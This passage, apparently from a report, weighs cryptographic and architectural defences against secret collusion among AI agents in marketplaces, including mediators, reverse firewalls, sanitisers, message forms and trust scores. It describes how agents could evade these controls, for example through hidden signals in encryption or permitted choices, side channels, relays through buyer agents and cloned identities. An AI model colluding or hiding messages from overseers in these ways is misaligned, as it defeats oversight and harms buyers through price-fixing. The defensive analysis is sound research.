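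Their protocol has two stages. Before the deal, the players generate all the random numbers they will need. They could hide signals in these numbers, but they have not yet seen any cards, so they have no secrets about the game to pass on. After the deal, everyone sees every message, and the protocol uses no new randomness. Once a player has chosen its move, there is only one message it can send without making the honest players stop the game. The player uses an unusual kind of zero-knowledge proof to show that it sent the right message, and this proof also has only one acceptable form.

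The first stage requires physical envelopes. Each player's secret key depends on random numbers that the other players put in sealed envelopes on the table before anyone opens one. A player therefore cannot tell an accomplice its key in advance. An accomplice who had the key could extract secrets from the player's later proofs.

Lepinski and colleagues prove that such a protocol exists for every finite game in which all players see each move, provided that certain functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. They also show that the result fails in general without envelopes, in games with no fixed end, and in games with private moves. For example, poker has a collusion-free protocol if players announce which cards they are exchanging, but not if they announce only how many.

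A single auction with open bids could meet these conditions, but suppliers that quote privately to a buyer would be making private moves. The bigger difficulty is that the protocol assumes players have no other connection during the game, which is unrealistic for agents on the internet. Lepinski and colleagues also accept that players could signal through the timing of their messages. The protocol allows players to talk before and after the game, so two suppliers could agree in advance whose turn it is to win and would not need to signal during the auction.

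Alwen, shelat and Visconti later replaced the envelopes with a mediator that handles all the messages. With some encryption methods, anyone can combine an encrypted number with a fresh encryption of zero. The result looks different but still decrypts to the original number, so any signal in the sender's choice of encryption disappears. The mediator can do this without learning the number. Other researchers extended the approach to any joint computation. The protocol carries no hidden signals as long as the mediator is honest. A dishonest mediator may let signals through, but the protocol's ordinary protections, including privacy, still hold. A marketplace operator could therefore remove signals hidden in the encryption of bids without reading the bids.

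A buyer that distrusts only its own agent could use something simpler, a reverse firewall. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz proposed the idea in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* (2015), after Edward Snowden revealed that US intelligence had tampered with computer hardware on its way to customers. The firewall sits between a user's computer and the outside world and alters the messages that pass through. It must leave a correctly working protocol intact, preserve the protocol's security however the computer behaves, and stop the computer from leaking information. It holds none of the user's secrets. The user can connect several firewalls from different suppliers in a row and remain protected even if only one works properly.

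Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz built a protocol that lets two parties privately compute any function of their data, with a firewall that protects each party even if the other has tampered with that party's computer. In 2020, Chakraborty, Dziembowski and Nielsen extended the idea to secure multiparty computation with participants that actively cheat, in *Reverse Firewalls for Actively Secure MPCs*. Researchers usually assume that a compromised device still carries out the protocol's visible task correctly, but a misbehaving agent might not.

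A reverse firewall could help a buyer whose purchasing agent tries to leak the spending ceiling through the details of its encryption. It would not help against suppliers that want their agents to collude, because they could choose not to install one. Like a paraphrasing program, it also cannot remove a signal hidden in the agent's legitimate choices.

### Controlling who may write to whom

A marketplace might want sales agents to write to buyers but not to one another. Ordinary encryption controls who can read a message but doesn't stop a sender from passing one to an accomplice. In *Access Control Encryption for General Policies from Standard Assumptions*, Kim and Wu (2017) credit Damgård and co-authors with introducing a method in 2016 that controls both who can read messages and whom each sender can send them to.

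All messages pass through a server called the sanitiser. In the simplest version, the sanitiser and every permitted sender know a secret number α. The sender supplies two encrypted numbers, *a* and the message *m*. The sanitiser picks a random number *s* and, without decrypting anything, computes an encryption of

(*a* − α) × *s* + *m*

A permitted sender uses *a* = α, so the first part is zero and the receiver gets *m*. Suppose α is 7 and the message is 20, again modulo 101. A sender that doesn't know α and guesses 4 produces −3*s* + 20. The receiver gets 5 if *s* is 5 and 31 if *s* is 30. Because the sender can't predict *s*, the receiver learns nothing from the result, even if the two are working together.

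The sanitiser learns each message's timing and length, but not its content or sender. It also doesn't need to know who may write to whom. A company could therefore hire an outsider to run it without revealing its business. But the outsider must be honest about blocking, because they could otherwise pass the original message straight to the receiver. The resources needed for the simplest version also grow in proportion to the number of roles. Kim and Wu showed how to support more general policies without unusual mathematical assumptions.

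This method would enforce a ban on direct messages between sales agents while keeping their negotiations with buyers private. But a permitted sender can still say anything, and could lend its secret number to someone else. The sales agents could also use a different network or get a buyer's agent to relay their notes. The ban would also prevent joint bids that are otherwise allowed, unless the marketplace granted exceptions.

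### Forms and message limits

An overseer can also restrict what permitted agents say by giving them a form to fill in. Suppose an offer consists of a price between $8,000 and $12,000 in steps of $10 and one of four delivery days. There are 401 possible prices, so the form can carry at most

log₂(401 × 4) ≈ 10.6 bits

An agent that may send three offers can convey about 32 bits, far too little for a page of instructions. Limiting offers to steps of $500 would leave only nine prices and reduce the total to about 15.5 bits, but the parties might then have to settle up to $250 away from the price they would have chosen. Even 15.5 bits is well above the two bits that can rig an auction among four suppliers.

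Forms can stop agents from discussing a complicated scheme, but they also stop a supplier from mentioning that a part is out of stock and suggesting a replacement. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues consider free-form communication essential for handling a wide range of tasks, and accept that it makes secret collusion possible. Forms are therefore most practical for routine purchases, where the parties know in advance what they need to say.

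Someone also has to check that each message fits the permitted format. If the marketplace did this by reading the messages, it would see every offer. Budzyn and colleagues suggest that the sender instead attach a zero-knowledge proof that the message fits the format, so that others can check and route it without decrypting it.

### Two architectures from 2026

MAGIQ uses structured messages and lets each agent's owner set limits on the agent's contacts, messages and time. Each message includes its purpose, data, context and sender. When one agent coordinates several others, an overall limit applies to the group. The structure makes messages attributable but does not by itself restrict them to a few fixed answers, so an agent within its limit could still send detailed instructions in the data field.

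This works without any intermediary reading the messages. The company that runs the registry may still be able to infer which users and agents deal with each other, and Avizheh and colleagues say they have not analysed how much it could learn. Overseers might welcome this information, but honest companies might object to the registry's operator knowing all their business partners.

Because owners set the limits, colluding suppliers could choose generous ones. A marketplace could require lower limits, but it would need to be sure that each supplier had registered all its agents. Avizheh and colleagues note that an attacker can clone a corrupted agent, and clones that pass as separate agents could each have their own limit.

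Orange's October 2026 design puts more emphasis on monitoring. Each agent's identity is recorded on a ledger that only approved organisations can change, and its permissions last for a single task. Before two agents exchange anything, both prove who they are. Signatures show whether an intermediate agent has altered a message. A separate service gives each agent a trust score based on its speed, its costs, the proofs it has supplied, and reports from monitoring software. Riskier tasks require higher scores. If an agent's score falls below a minimum, a smart contract revokes its permissions and cuts it off from the network.

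Budzyn and colleagues acknowledge that proofs may take too long to generate, that messages grow as each agent in a chain adds its own proof, and that a revoked agent might make new connections before the ledger has updated.

The trust score would be a weak defence against price-fixing. Two sales agents that collude quickly, cheaply and within their permissions would do well on most of its measures. The monitoring reports could lower their scores, but only if somebody recognised the collusion, and a supplier might control the machine that produces the reports. Automatic revocation also makes false alarms more harmful. Most alarms about a rare offence concern honest agents, so the network would regularly cut off suppliers that had done nothing wrong.

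### Comparing the designs

| Design | Who can read the messages | Main cost | Collusion it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor with every key | the monitor, at any time | exposes all honest business to one party | hidden signals, tacit coordination |
| Logs kept by each principal | each principal, for its own agent | stored text that thieves could steal | schemes that benefit the principals who keep the logs |
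| Copies sealed for an outside body | the body, once set conditions are met | valuable keys, disputes over jurisdiction | extra encryption, hidden signals, tacit coordination |
| Mediator or sanitiser | only the intended recipients | all traffic has to pass through one service | signals in permitted choices, other channels, earlier agreements |
| Forms and message limits | only the recipients, if proofs replace inspection | less flexible negotiation | schemes that need only a few bits, tacit coordination |

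A company that runs all its agents loses little by keeping full logs, since it is entitled to read everything anyway. It mainly has to protect the logs from thieves and from the agents themselves.

For a marketplace, the most promising combination is complete logs at each end, daily fingerprints, and a contractual duty to produce the logs when bids or metadata give reasonable grounds for suspicion. The operator would not normally see prices or customer lists. A supplier could still leave messages out of its log, but its partner might expose the omission, and a burst of network traffic with no matching entries would be hard to explain. Sealing copies for an outside body would add some protection against suppliers that destroy their logs, but it would also create keys worth stealing. That may be justified in a market with a history of cartels, but not in every market.

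The fifth premise is convincing if "some ability to monitor" means that investigators with good grounds can obtain records. It is much less convincing as a reason for giving anyone standing access to all messages, which would expose every honest company's communications and still miss tacit coordination and well-hidden signals. On the open internet, where no operator can set terms, a general duty to keep records would need a law covering far more than the AI Act's high-risk list. The law would also have to exempt or strictly protect agents that handle people's private correspondence.
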